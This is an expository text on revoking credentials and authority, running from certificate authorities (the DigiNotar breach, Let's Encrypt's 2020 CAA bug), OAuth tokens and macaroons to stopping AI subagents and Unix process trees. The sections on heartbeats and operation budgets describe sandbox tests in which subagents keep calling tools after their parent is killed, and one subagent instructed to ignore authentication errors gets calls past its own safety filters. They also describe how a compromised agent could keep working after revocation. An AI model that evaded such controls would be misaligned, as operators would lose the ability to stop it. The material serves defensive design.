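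Firefox's CRLite covers every revoked certificate that appears in the public logs of issued certificates. It needs only about 300 kilobytes of downloads a day because it uses filters, which are compact structures for testing whether an item belongs to a set. A small filter sometimes flags an item that isn't in the set, but the logs show which certificates exist, so Mozilla can find these false alarms in advance and correct them with a second filter. Firefox updates its copy every 12 hours and checks it without contacting anyone, so a thief in the café can't block the check. He could block the updates, but only while the victim is on his network.

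Mozilla turned on CRLite for all desktop users in Firefox 137 and announced that version 142 would stop using OCSP for certificates that attest only to control of a domain. Mozilla claims that Firefox is the first and only browser with fast, complete and private revocation checking, and the comparison with CRLSets supports the part about completeness. Firefox can still accept a certificate for several hours after it is revoked, because the certificate authority has to publish the revocation and Firefox then has to fetch the next update.

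### DigiNotar

These methods all require the authority to know which certificates to revoke. DigiNotar, a Dutch authority that served ordinary websites and the Dutch government, did not know this.

An intruder broke into DigiNotar's web servers on 17 June 2011, reached the part of the network that held the signing servers by 1 July, and issued the first rogue certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July, when staff repaired a routine test that compared issued certificates with the company's records. According to *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach "Operation Black Tulip"* (Prins, 2011), an interim report by the security firm Fox-IT, DigiNotar then revoked 128 certificates, another 129 two days later, and 75 more on 27 July. By the end of the month it believed it had contained the break-in.

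DigiNotar had missed a certificate for every address ending in google.com. From 4 August somebody used it to pose as Google, almost entirely to people in Iran, probably to read their email. DigiNotar couldn't have put the certificate on a revocation list, because its systems had no record of the serial number. Checking it by OCSP wouldn't have helped either, because under the standard of the time servers normally returned "good" for serial numbers they had no record of.

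The attack came to light on 28 August, after an Iranian Gmail user posted a warning that Chrome had shown him. Chrome had an extra check for Google's own certificates, separate from its check of the certificate path. DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next day. From browsers' requests to the OCSP server, Hoogstraaten and colleagues counted 298,140 internet addresses that had received the certificate, 95% of them in Iran. They call this a very rough guide to the number of people, since several people can share an address and some older browsers never sent these requests.

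On 1 September DigiNotar reversed its server's default, so that it returned "revoked" for every serial number not on a list of known good ones. This is sensible when the records are incomplete, but it still wasn't safe. The intruder had controlled all eight signing servers and could have issued certificates with the same serial numbers and dates as genuine ones, which the list would let through.

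The signer writes the date on a certificate, so an intruder who controls the signer can backdate it. This ruled out distrusting only the certificates DigiNotar had issued since July, as several people suggested. Griffiths and Wade could rely on dates in System R because the database stamped each grant itself.

The only remaining option was to remove the whole authority. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) gives three reasons for the removal. DigiNotar had known of fraudulent certificates for six weeks without telling Mozilla, although some were for Mozilla's own site. Nobody knew how many existed, because the intruder had issued some without proper logging. Attackers were already using them. Fox-IT later identified 531 fraudulent certificates and described its list as incomplete.

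Removing DigiNotar's root wasn't enough, because other authorities had cross-signed its certificates. Mozilla's *Dis-trust DigiNotar root certificate* (2011) reports that Entrust and CyberTrust had done so. A Dutch health-care site, zorgwebtwente.nl, had a certificate path through Entrust, and the site of the town of Wageningen had one through the Dutch state's own root. Both paths would have stayed valid without DigiNotar's root. On 6 September Mozilla (2011) released a version of Firefox that explicitly distrusted the root and several intermediates. Microsoft did much the same. *More on DigiNotar Certificates, and September Bulletins* (Voss, 2011) lists six more certificates that Microsoft had to block, three signed by Entrust and three by GTE CyberTrust.

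Explicit distrust resembles the denials that Bertino and colleagues proposed for databases, which override other people's grants. Some Firefox users were confused to find DigiNotar still on the browser's list after the update, and deleted it. Daniel Veditz replied for Mozilla that the entry marked DigiNotar as untrusted. Without it, DigiNotar would be merely unknown, and Firefox lets users make exceptions for unknown authorities.

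Each software maker keeps its own list of trusted certificate authorities, so no single party could revoke trust for everyone. Mozilla's decision protected only Mozilla's users, and only once they had installed the update.

Removing DigiNotar harmed innocent customers. The Dutch government had asked Mozilla to spare its own certificates, which it believed the intruder had not reached. Mozilla agreed, then withdrew the exemption on 2 September after the government had audited DigiNotar and changed its mind. According to IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*, the removal disrupted public services. Mozilla worked with volunteers and a Dutch digital-rights group to contact the owners of affected sites. The cascade would have worked without those messages, but the owners needed them to get back online. A reader of Mozilla's announcement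 complained that it had punished large numbers of innocent customers. Veditz replied that nobody knew enough about the fraudulent certificates to block them alone, and that leaving DigiNotar in place would have endangered many more people.

The court in Haarlem declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September. DigiNotar's new managers revoked all its remaining government certificates on 28 September. Most of the public certificates lasted until 1 November, but by then they were of little use because the browsers had stopped accepting them.

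### Let's Encrypt in 2020

A certificate authority may also decide not to revoke certificates even when it knows exactly which ones it should, as Let's Encrypt did in 2020 with more than a million certificates.

The owner of a domain can publish a CAA record, which names the authorities that may issue certificates for it. Authorities have to check this record no more than eight hours before issuing. On 29 February 2020, Let's Encrypt found a bug in how its software did this check for certificates covering several domains. If ten domains needed a fresh check, the software picked one and checked it ten times. Let's Encrypt could therefore issue a certificate for one of the other nine even if that domain's owner had forbidden it since the previous check.

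The bug affected 3,048,289 certificates, about 2.6% of those in use. Hardly any of them posed a security risk, according to Let's Encrypt's *2020.02.29 CAA Rechecking Bug* (2020), but industry rules required Let's Encrypt to revoke them all by 03:00 UTC on 5 March. It emailed the owners it had addresses for, and they replaced over 1.7 million certificates in less than 48 hours. Hours before the deadline, it estimated that more than a million would still be in place when the deadline came. Revoking those would have caused visitors to the sites to see security warnings, so Let's Encrypt did not revoke them.

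It did revoke 1,706,505 certificates that it was confident their owners had replaced, which should have disturbed almost nobody. It also revoked 445 others because their domains' CAA records forbade it to issue certificates at the time it found the bug. These were the only certificates it had found that conflicted with their owners' current instructions.

This seems the right choice. The rule treated all three million certificates alike because they had the same procedural flaw, while Let's Encrypt separated them by how much harm the flaw could do. But Let's Encrypt was judging its own mistake, and an authority can get that judgment wrong, as DigiNotar did in July 2011 when it thought it had its problem under control. An authority that finds revocation burdensome will always have some reason to leave certificates in place, and the outsiders who rely on them are poorly placed to check that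 reason.

Let's Encrypt could wait partly because its certificates last only 90 days, so any it had not revoked would expire by the end of May.

### The end of OCSP

By the middle of the 2020s, authorities no longer had to offer OCSP. Let's Encrypt switched its service off on 6 August 2025 and now publishes only revocation lists. Aas (2025) gives privacy as the main reason in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*. When a browser uses OCSP to check a site's certificate, the authority learns which site someone at the browser's IP address is visiting. Let's Encrypt didn't keep these records, but it could have kept them by accident or under a government order. Investigators of the DigiNotar attack could count the victims and place them in Iran only because DigiNotar had such logs.

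The service was also expensive to run. At its peak in 2025, Let's Encrypt handled about 340 billion OCSP requests a month. The requests slowed browsing too, as Mozilla found that each one typically delayed a Firefox connection by 100 milliseconds.

Let's Encrypt stopped including its OCSP server's address in new certificates more than 90 days before shutting the server down, so by August no valid certificate pointed to it. Google's certificate authority planned to do the same, but some customers still depended on OCSP, and Google Trust Services' *October 2025* (2025) postponed the removal to 1 May 2026.

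### Letting certificates expire

The remaining alternative is to issue certificates that don't last long enough to need revoking. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary group of authorities and browser makers that sets rules for publicly trusted certificates, voted to shorten their maximum lifetime in stages. Twenty-five authorities voted in favour and five abstained. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla all voted in favour. Helme, in *Shorter certificates are coming*, sets out the schedule:

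| Certificates issued from | Maximum lifetime |
|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

The limit in force in October 2026 is therefore 200 days. Stanford University IT's *Certificates limited to 199-day expirations* warns staff that most major browsers flag, or soon will flag, sites whose certificates exceed it.

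Since January 2026, any site owner has been able to ask Let's Encrypt for a certificate that lasts 160 hours, a little under seven days (McPherrin, 2026, *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*). The default is still 90 days, but in *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*, Let's Encrypt promises a maximum of 45 days by February 2028.

The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) explains why the members prefer expiry to revocation. Revocation works only if somebody notices the problem, the authority then revokes the certificate and publishes the fact, and each browser receives it. The Forum notes that authorities don't always revoke on time even when they know which certificates are affected. A browser can enforce an expiry date with only the certificate and its own clock, a method the Forum calls "incredibly reliable".

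Expiry also ends certificates that nobody thinks to revoke. Many site owners let a hosting company obtain and keep the certificate for their domain. If an owner moves to another host, the old host may still have a valid certificate and its private key. *Managed TLS Under Migration* finds that revocation plays little practical part in such moves. The owner doesn't hold the private key or manage how the host issues certificates. A certificate authority could revoke the certificate if the owner proved control of the domain, but hosting services rarely provide for this. Revoking might also break other people's sites, because one certificate can cover the domains of several customers. With a 47-day limit on certificate lifetimes, the old host's certificate expires within that time without anyone having to request it.

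*Fine-grained CDN Delegation* (2025) proposes that the owner delegate directly to the host, with a certificate that expires so soon that browsers don't have to check whether it has been revoked. To end the arrangement, the owner stops renewing the certificate. Issuers of access tokens for software use the same method, often with much shorter lifetimes.

The DigiNotar attack illustrates how shorter certificate lifetimes can limit damage. A 47-day certificate issued on 10 July 2011 would have lapsed on 26 August, three days before DigiNotar revoked the one for Google, but the attack would still have run for three weeks. Under a 160-hour limit, a certificate issued on 24 July, the last day on which Fox-IT found traces of the intruder, would have lapsed on 31 July, four days before the attack began. This assumes that the intruder had not postdated any certificates and that browsers enforced the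 limit, since an intruder who controls an authority's servers would ignore it.

The drawback is that owners have to renew every good certificate on time, which means renewing a 398-day certificate about once a year, a 47-day one about eight times, and a 160-hour one at least 55 times. The shorter lifetimes make renewal by hand impractical. Many owners haven't fully automated renewal, so Let's Encrypt has no plan to make six-day certificates the default. The Forum is also cutting how long an authority can rely on an earlier check of who controls a domain, from 398 days to 10, so that check has to be automated too. De Wet reports in *45-day certificates from May, says Let's Encrypt after dismantling OCSP* that the change by Let's Encrypt affects 700 million websites and that Let's Encrypt advises owners to use a service that monitors their certificates.

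Expiry also changes the kind of error a failure causes. A lost message under soft-fail checking leaves a bad certificate in use, which is under-revocation, whereas a missed renewal under expiry takes a good site offline. A long outage at a certificate authority could do this to all its customers at once. When Let's Encrypt found the 2020 bug, it stopped issuing certificates for a little over two hours. A stoppage that short would hardly matter even to a site with six-day certificates, but in a week-long stoppage all such certificates would expire.

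Expiry does not remove a delegate who can still renew. If the old host still controls the domain's settings, it can pass the certificate authority's check and get a new certificate. The owner has to take back those settings, and then the host's last certificate will expire on its own.

The new limits apply only to certificates for sites. Roots and many intermediates last for years, because replacing a root means changing the list of trusted roots in every browser and device that relies on it. If another authority fails as DigiNotar did, browser makers will again have to block it and find the certificates that others have signed for it. Certificates for the sites below it will fail at the next check, but only in software that has received the new list.

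## Access tokens, derived credentials and expiry

A program that wants to use a service on someone's behalf usually presents an access token. Suppose the owner of the building firm wants an AI agent to order from his account with an online timber merchant. If he gave the agent his password, it could do anything he can do there, and he could stop it only by changing the password. OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard, lets him approve a limited grant on the merchant's own page. The merchant's authorization server, the program that issues and cancels tokens, then gives the agent its own tokens.

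The grant has a scope, which lists what the agent may do, such as read prices and place orders. The agent often receives an access token and a refresh token. It sends the access token, which typically lasts between 15 minutes and an hour, with every request. It sends the refresh token only to the authorization server, which returns a new access token. If the owner disconnects the agent, the server can refuse the refresh token at once, but the last access token may keep working, depending on how the merchant built the system.

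### What OAuth revocation requires

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (RFC 7009; Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) is the standard for cancelling these tokens. It describes how a program asks the server to cancel a token, for example because the user has logged out or uninstalled the program. Servers must be able to cancel refresh tokens, but the standard only recommends that they be able to cancel access tokens.

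The cascade covers tokens that came from the same grant. If a program revokes its refresh token, the server should also revoke the grant's access tokens, provided it supports revoking them. If the program revokes an access token, the server may also revoke the refresh token. "OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation" (Lodderstedt et al.) leaves the rest to each server's policy, since every program must already be ready to lose a token at any moment.

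Servers have used that freedom in different ways. Resend's *Revoke Token*, a manual page from an email service, says that cancelling a refresh token ends every token under the grant, and that a program can't cancel an access token separately. Connect2id's *OAuth 2.0 token revocation endpoint* describes a wider cascade, which also ends other tokens the same program holds for the same user. Ping Identity's */oauth2/token/revoke* describes a server that requires separate requests to revoke tokens from different grants.

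Under RFC 7009 a program can cancel only its own tokens, because the server checks that the token was issued to the program making the request. A site manager could therefore cancel her own key but not the roofer's. The standard does not cover how the owner withdraws a grant, which he does on whatever page the merchant gives him.

The server's success code doesn't confirm that a token has been cancelled, because the server sends the same code when it doesn't recognise the token. A program that sends a garbled copy therefore gets a success code while the real token stays valid. Cancellations may also reach some of the merchant's servers later than others, as with the relays that Liu and colleagues tested.

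### Looking a token up or reading it

Some access tokens are only a reference number. Each time an agent presents one, the service looks it up with the authorization server, so a cancelled token fails at the next request. This adds an extra message to each request, and the service can't work while the authorization server is down.

Other access tokens are self-contained. They include the scope, an expiry time and the issuer's signature, so a service can check them without contacting the issuer. Cancelling the token at the issuer doesn't change the agent's copy, which still passes these checks until it expires. Lodderstedt and colleagues suggest that the issuer either notify the services directly, for which no standard existed in 2013, or keep access tokens short-lived and let programs renew them. If tokens last 15 minutes, a revoked agent can keep working for up to 15 minutes before its renewal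 fails. Browser makers faced a similar choice between OCSP queries and short-lived certificates.

### Exchanged tokens

A service that receives a token may need to call another service to finish the job, as when the agent places an order and the merchant's ordering service has to call the warehouse. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines how the ordering service can exchange the agent's token for a new one, which may have a narrower scope and work only at the warehouse. The new token in its example lasts one minute.

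OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693) describes the exchange as typically a one-time event that "does not create a tight linkage between the input and output tokens". The authorization server may consider the old token's expiry when it sets the new one's, but later changes to the old token don't carry over. Passing on a revocation may be desirable, but it isn't a general property of the protocol and depends on the implementation. The server can even issue a refresh token so that work continues after the original credential is no longer valid, for instance while the user is away. If the server's policy allows it, an agent could exchange a token a minute before it expires for access that lasts for weeks.

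The contents of the new token affect whether anyone could trace it later. In what Jones and colleagues call impersonation, the token identifies only the user, so the warehouse can't tell whether the order came through the purchasing agent or another one. Under delegation, the token also identifies the program acting for the user, and a field called "act" can list the earlier programs in the chain. A cascade needs such a list. But Asor (2026), in *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains*, a proposal for a new standard, points out that a recipient should consider only the current actor, and that the earlier names are a history for auditors.

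### Macaroons and Biscuit

The authorization server takes part in every exchange, so it could keep a record, but other kinds of token let their holders pass on narrower copies without notifying anyone.

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduced a token of this kind, called a macaroon. Anyone who holds one can add a restriction to it, called a caveat. Whoever receives an unchanged macaroon has the giver's full authority, so a careful holder adds a caveat before passing it on (Hacking Distributed, 2014).

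Macaroons depend on HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short code. Nobody can compute the code without the key, or work back from the code to the key. The merchant keeps a root key K and computes

s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

The first macaroon consists of the identifier and s₀. To restrict it, the holder uses the latest code as the key for the next one:

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "only read prices")
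s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "only until Friday")

She passes on the identifier, the two caveats and the latest code, s₂, but not the earlier codes, s₀ and s₁. The recipient can add a third caveat but can't remove the first two, because that would require an earlier code. To check the macaroon, the merchant uses the identifier to find K, repeats the calculation, compares the result with the last code and tests each caveat.

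Every service that checks a macaroon this way needs the root key, which would also let it make macaroons. Biscuit tokens avoid this by using public-key signatures, so a service can check a token without being able to issue one. Holders can still narrow a token's permissions offline. Asor objects that Biscuit's own data format, which includes a small logic language, doesn't fit the formats OAuth uses.

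Unlike System R, the issuer in either design has no list of descendants to walk down. It can still revoke from the top in several ways, because every copy depends on the token it came from.

The merchant can delete the root key for an identifier. Every macaroon with that identifier then fails, however many times people have copied and narrowed it. If the merchant used one identifier for all the firm's agents, they all lose access.

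Revoking access lower down the chain is harder. The merchant recomputes every intermediate code when it checks a macaroon, so it could refuse any whose calculation passes through s₁. But somebody would have to send it s₁, and this works only if the giver added a caveat. If the site manager handed over an unchanged copy, the merchant can't tell it from hers.

A caveat can also require proof from a third party, in the form of a second token called a discharge macaroon. In an example from Soabits (2014), Alice lets Bob see her pictures on a photo site, and Bob lets Cecilia see one of them, provided Twitter confirms who she is. Cecilia gets a discharge macaroon confirming her identity and sends it along with the macaroon from Bob. If discharge macaroons expire after five minutes, the third party can end someone's access by not issuing another. Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical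 Credentials*, notes that an issued discharge macaroon stays valid until it expires, so its lifetime sets the stale window.

If all this fails, the issuer can wait for expiry. According to *Macaroons* (Madden, 2024), a macaroon used with OAuth expires at the earliest of its original expiry time and any that holders have added, so a copy can't outlast the token it came from. Madden also lists the lack of a standard for macaroons as a reason not to use them.

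### The five parties, with two tokens

Suppose the owner, P, has connected two agents, A and B, to the merchant. Both agents use a subagent, C, which starts a program, D. The merchant issues A and B macaroons with different identifiers. A and B each give C a narrowed copy of their macaroon, so C holds two tokens, and it makes D's token from one of them. P then has the merchant cancel the identifier of A's macaroon.

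| | C | D, with a token made from A's | D, with a token made from B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate identifiers for A and B | Keeps access through B | Loses access | Keeps access |
| One identifier for both | Loses access | Loses access | Loses access |

Whether D keeps its access depends on which token C used. In System R it depended on whether B's grant to C came before C's grant to D. As in the capability systems that Griffiths and Wade describe, A can count on everything made from its token ending when that token does. But C may not have chosen the token on purpose. If its software uses the first token on a list, the order of the list determines whether D keeps its access after P's decision about A. The damage is small as long as somebody notices that D has stopped, because C can make D a new token from B's copy without asking anyone.

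If C and D had got their tokens by exchange, RFC 8693 would not require the server to cancel them when P disconnects A. Both tokens could work until they expired, which is under-revocation. If C then asked to cancel the token it got through A, a server like Connect2id's would over-revoke by also cancelling the one C got through B, because both tokens belong to the same program and the same user.

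Revocation is delayed when D is offline. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that is disconnected when someone revokes its ancestor, and whose descendant later presents a grant stored earlier. In their design, the point of use checks the whole ancestry before each protected action and refuses a descendant of the revoked agent unless it has obtained a new grant that doesn't derive from that line.

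### Leases and heartbeats

Access tokens involve the same trade-off as certificates: short lifetimes require frequent renewal, while long ones can leave a token usable long after the authority behind it has been revoked. Gray and Cheriton addressed a similar trade-off in 1989 for computers that keep copies of files from a shared server. They gave each computer a lease, a right that ends after a fixed time unless the holder renews it. Before changing a file, the server requests approval from the leaseholders. If one has crashed or lost its connection, the server waits only until that lease expires.

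Deochake, who works at the security company SentinelOne, applies the idea to subagents, whose tokens may stay valid for an hour after an operator has stopped the agent in charge. In his scheme a subagent's credential may be valid for a day, but it works only together with a recent heartbeat from its parent. A heartbeat is a short signed message that the parent sends at regular intervals. Each time a subagent wants to use a tool, the following happens:

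1. The tool's gateway sends the subagent a random number.
2. The subagent signs that number together with the parent's latest heartbeat, and returns both with its credential.
3. The gateway checks the age of the heartbeat against its own clock, then checks the parent's signature, the link between the parent and this subagent, and the subagent's signature.

The gateway needs only its clock and a stored copy of the parent's public key to check a heartbeat. When the operator stops the parent, the heartbeats stop, and the subagent's last one soon becomes too old. No revocation message has to arrive, so even a gateway cut off from the rest of the network starts refusing the subagent on time.

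Deochake proves a limit on the stale window W:

W ≤ W_max + Δ + ε

W_max is the greatest age the gateway accepts, Δ the interval between heartbeats, and ε the greatest difference between the clocks. With heartbeats every 10 seconds, a maximum age of 30 seconds and clocks up to a second apart, the limit is 30 + 10 + 1 = 41 seconds. The sum includes Δ because the gateway counts age in whole intervals. It treats a heartbeat sent at 12:00:00 as fresh for that interval and the next three, until the gateway's clock reaches 12:00:40. If that clock is a second slow, the true time is then 12:00:41. An operator who stops the parent just after 12:00:00 waits 41 seconds, while one who stops it at 12:00:09 waits 32.

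Deochake's measurements mostly agree with the limit. Without a clock difference, he measured 39.2 seconds against a limit of 40. He calls this a 90-fold improvement on OAuth, which is true for tokens that last an hour. Compared with the five-minute certificates he also considers, the improvement would be 7.5-fold.

He also tested the scheme in a sandbox with five subagents running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. After he killed the parent agent, subagents with ordinary OAuth tokens made 175 more tool calls in 44.7 seconds, and their tokens still had most of an hour left. With heartbeats, they made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and then none. A chart in the paper omits those 48 calls, showing zero for heartbeats and 175 for OAuth. In another test, he told a subagent to ignore authentication errors and carry on, and the gateway refused all ten of its attempts. Safety filters inside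 the agent's own software let 20 calls through under the same instruction.

The paper's cascade test used a tree of 49 agents, with a root, 3 coordinators, 15 workers and 30 sub-workers. After the root was killed, all the other agents lost access within 16 seconds, under the limit of 20. A smaller test with three levels took 8.16 seconds, slightly over its limit of 8, but the paper counts it as a pass.

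It's less clear how the cascade gets past the first level. The paper's printed procedure checks only the direct parent's heartbeat, although a later passage assumes one signature for every level. If gateways follow the printed procedure and P stops A, C's credential from A fails within 41 seconds. But C is still running and sending heartbeats, so D can keep working even if A was C's only source of authority. A well-behaved C could stop its heartbeats when its parent's stopped, but a compromised one wouldn't. The gateway therefore has to check for a fresh heartbeat from every ancestor. In the 49-agent test, the lowest agents lost access no later than the coordinators, which suggests that the gateways did something similar.

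The scheme can't help if a thief steals the parent's heartbeat key, because the thief can produce heartbeats for as long as the gateways trust that key. Somebody then has to tell every gateway to stop trusting it, and a broken connection can again delay the message. Deochake proposes keeping the key in protected hardware. The time limit also starts only when the operator stops the parent, and the operator may take an hour to notice that something is wrong.

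The short window can also stop healthy agents. If heartbeats can't get through for 40 seconds, every subagent stops, even though nobody has revoked anything. In a simulation where the network lost 10% of heartbeats, gateways wrongly refused 0.15% of requests. To reduce such refusals, Deochake suggests that a parent hand out heartbeats for future intervals in advance. A subagent with three spare heartbeats can use them after its parent has stopped, which adds 30 seconds to the window, although Deochake says the change doesn't weaken safety. Ending that extra time early requires replacing the parent's key at every gateway over the network, which the scheme was meant to do without.

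### Counting operations instead of seconds

A 41-second window matters little if an agent makes one call a minute, but a fast agent could make thousands in that time. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) therefore proposes limiting each credential to n operations, after which the agent has to ask the issuer for a new one. If the agent has used k operations when the issuer revokes its authority, it can perform at most n − k more, however fast it works. Under a time limit, the maximum number of operations after revocation is the agent's speed multiplied by the credential's lifetime.

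Parakhin, of the identity-management company Okta, compared this with three other methods in a simulation that runs in abstract time steps. The others were notifying every agent immediately, letting a timed lease expire, and having agents check with the issuer at intervals. The table gives the average number of operations agents carried out after losing their authority.

| Scenario | Immediate notice | Timed lease | Periodic check | Operation budget |
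|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking cascade | 14.9 | 29.9 | 35.3 | 32.3 |
| One fast agent | 500 | 6,000 | 2,400 | 50 |
| Agent that suddenly speeds up | 108.0 | 2,950.8 | 10.8 | 16.0 |

The second row is the best case for budgets. An agent making 100 calls per step with a 60-step lease makes 6,000 calls before the lease expires, whereas a budget of 50 calls stops it after 50.

In the banking scenario, an attacker takes over a payment agent, and the revocation has to pass down a chain of three agents. Here the budget allowed slightly more unauthorised operations than the lease and more than twice as many as immediate notice. Each agent acted on about half the steps, so a budget of 60 operations lasted about 120 steps, the same as the lease. The revocation came at step 100, with 20 steps left on the lease. Three agents acting every other step for 20 steps make 30 unauthorised operations, almost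 exactly the simulated figure. If the revocation had come at step 10, the budget and the lease would both have allowed far more. Under immediate notice, the number depended only on the 10 steps a message took to arrive.

The guarantee also applies to each credential, not to the cascade as a whole. If A, C and D each have a budget of 50 calls, they can make 150 calls in total after P revokes A's authority, and every further subagent adds 50. One remedy would be to divide A's budget among its descendants. Zhu and Wang do this with spending limits, requiring an agent that splits into several to divide its remaining limit among them.

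With a budget of 50 operations, an agent that makes one call a week could use a revoked credential for almost a year, so the credential also needs an expiry date. The operation count has to be stored where the agent can't alter it. If the agent uses its credential at several services, they have to share a counter, which gives up some of the independence of self-contained tokens. Parakhin acknowledges that a hostile agent could use its remaining operations for the most harmful actions available. Deleting a database, for example, takes only one operation. A smaller budget adds overhead because the agent has to ask the issuer for approval more often. With a budget of 50, 2% of operations need a fresh approval, compared with 10% for a budget of 10.

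### Draft standards for agents

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes the OAuth standards. People can also submit drafts, which lapse after six months unless renewed. Several of this year's drafts concern AI agents that delegate to other agents. The ones described here are proposals by individuals, and the IETF has not adopted any as a standard.

Asor's draft, dated 27 August 2026, adds the link between tokens that RFC 8693 leaves out. Each token in a chain contains a hash of its parent, a short code that would change if anyone altered or replaced the parent. An agent has to present the whole chain. The point of use checks every signature and hash, and confirms that no token allows more than its parent or lasts longer. It then refuses the request if any token in the chain is on a stored list of revoked tokens. So if P revokes A's token, D's request fails because D's chain includes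 A's token, and nobody has to find D first.

The draft leaves gaps, some on purpose. A token doesn't have to refer to a revocation list, and without that reference it can't be revoked before it expires. Local policy determines whether revoking a token also adds its descendants to the list. A stored list may be out of date, so Asor recommends that the tokens agents use to carry out actions last only seconds or minutes. Delegating a narrow task doesn't cancel the parent's token, so the parent can still do everything it could before. Each token has a single parent, so if C holds tokens from A and B and delegates to D, D's chain runs through only A or B, as with macaroons.

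Sato's *Multi-Agent Delegation in Sovereign Object Systems* (2026) takes the opposite approach and requires subagents to be registered. To start a subagent, an agent must ask a central component, which checks that the subagent's tools are a subset of the agent's own, gives the subagent a temporary identity and signs a record of who started it. The subagent can't begin work until that record exists. Each record also limits how many further levels of subagents can be created, and the limit falls by at least one at every level. Sato claims that a single decision can then "stop the entire tree". The records would supply the list of descendants that a macaroon's issuer lacks. But the list covers only subagents started through the central component, so if an agent reaches an outside service by another route and starts something there, the list won't include it.

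Another individual draft, *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), builds on token exchange but gives agents only narrower tokens tied to particular operations, never the underlying OAuth tokens. An agent that has never held the owner's token can't copy it to a subagent, so the owner has one fewer credential to track down when revoking access.

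## Stopping process trees and orphaned processes

A program can keep running after its token has stopped working. When Deochake killed the parent agent in his test, its subagents kept running, and his heartbeat mechanism only made the gateway refuse their calls. Such a subagent can still change files on its own machine, use up memory and try other services. The operator has to stop the program itself to end this.

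An operating system runs a program as one or more processes, each with its own memory and a process ID (PID). On Linux and other Unix systems, a parent process starts a child process by calling fork, which copies the parent. The child usually loads a different program straight away. Children can fork too, so the processes form a tree. The kernel, the core of the operating system, first starts init, which has PID 1 and sits at the top of the tree.

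To stop a process, a user or another program sends it a signal, a numbered notice that the kernel delivers. SIGTERM is a request to exit, and a program can save its work first or ignore the request. No program can ignore SIGKILL, because the kernel ends the process without running any more of its code. However, a process waiting for a faulty disk may not end until the wait is over.

### Killing a parent

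Killing a parent process does not kill its children. According to *_exit(3)*, a Linux manual page, the children are reassigned to init or to the nearest "subreaper". *PR_SET_CHILD_SUBREAPER(2const)* explains that a subreaper is a process that has marked itself to take the role of init for its descendants. That role is mainly to collect the exit status of each child that finishes. The new parent doesn't direct the orphan's work and may have no record of its purpose.

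Noncascading revocation in a database also gives a new parent to the delegates below the revoked one, but the owner can ask for a list of what he is taking over. On Unix, the kernel replaces the parent's number in the orphan's record. An operator who kills the site manager's process and then searches for its children finds none, because they now appear under init. System R, by contrast, could trace the grants that depended on a revoked one because its table still recorded the grantor.

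The operator can list the whole tree and then kill everything on the list. But a process may fork after he has made the list, and the new child won't be on it. One remedy is to work down from the top of the tree, pausing each process with the SIGSTOP signal before listing its children. He also has to act quickly, because the kernel reuses PIDs. If a process on his list has already ended, its PID may now belong to an unrelated program.

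A Linux process can also have the kernel signal it when its parent dies. Its own children don't inherit this setting, so a cascade down a chain of processes stops at the first one that hasn't set it for itself.

These rules apply directly to AI agents that run as processes. *Quine* (Ke, 2026) describes a runtime in which every agent is an ordinary Unix process and creates subagents by forking. In one run, an agent searching 1,000 files started ten workers, and some of those started 25 more, making 36 agents. Ke points out that standard Unix tools can kill or limit such agents without any special supervisor. They can do this to each agent separately, but a stop button that sent SIGKILL only to the top process would leave up to 35 others running until they finished or reached their own limits. Ke also lists child processes that the parent hasn't waited for among the resources released on exit.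 Linux doesn't end these children when it releases them; it gives them a new parent.

### Process groups and sessions

Unix could signal several processes at once long before AI agents existed. *credentials(7)*, another Linux manual page, describes two levels of grouping. A process group, often called a job, holds the processes that a shell (the program that reads typed commands) started for one command line. A session holds all the process groups from one login or terminal window. A child process starts in its parent's group and session.

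At most one process group in a session is in the foreground. When the user presses Ctrl-C, the terminal signals only that group. A program can also signal any group by its number, even after the parent has died, because the group lasts as long as it has a member.

A process can leave its process group by calling setsid, which makes it the leader of a new session whose ID is its own PID. Because all members of a group must belong to the same session, the process also gets a new group, and signals sent to the old group no longer reach it. Daemons, the background programs that provide services such as printing, call setsid so that they don't end with the terminal that started them. A daemon typically forks first, and the child calls setsid while the original process exits.

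Ordinary users can signal only their own processes, so a signal sent to a group won't reach a command running as the administrator. The kernel still reports success if it delivered the signal to at least one member. As with the success code for revoking an OAuth token, this doesn't mean that everything has stopped.

### A build and a web server

Suppose a developer opens a terminal and starts a web server in the background. She then starts a build, which turns source code into a program. The build starts a compiler and a cache daemon, which keeps compiled files for later builds and calls setsid.

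| Process | PID | Parent | Group | Session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell | 100 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Web server | 200 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Build | 300 | 100 | 300 | 100 |
| Compiler | 301 | 300 | 300 | 100 |
| Cache daemon | 302 | 300 | 302 | 302 |

Here is what survives, assuming that no program ignores a signal it could ignore:

| What she does | Shell | Web server | Build | Compiler | Cache daemon |
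|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends SIGKILL to process 300 | Runs | Runs | Ends | Runs | Runs |
| Presses Ctrl-C, or signals group 300 | Runs | Runs | Ends | Ends | Runs |
| Closes the terminal window | Ends | Ends | Ends | Ends | Runs |

In the first row, the compiler becomes an orphan and keeps working for a build that no longer exists. In the third, the shell receives SIGHUP, the "hang-up" signal, and passes it to its jobs. The 2016 Fedora Linux proposal *KillUserProcesses=yes by default* notes that this depends on the shell, because bash sends SIGHUP to its children but tcsh does not. A program can also ignore SIGHUP, and the nohup command starts a program with SIGHUP ignored.

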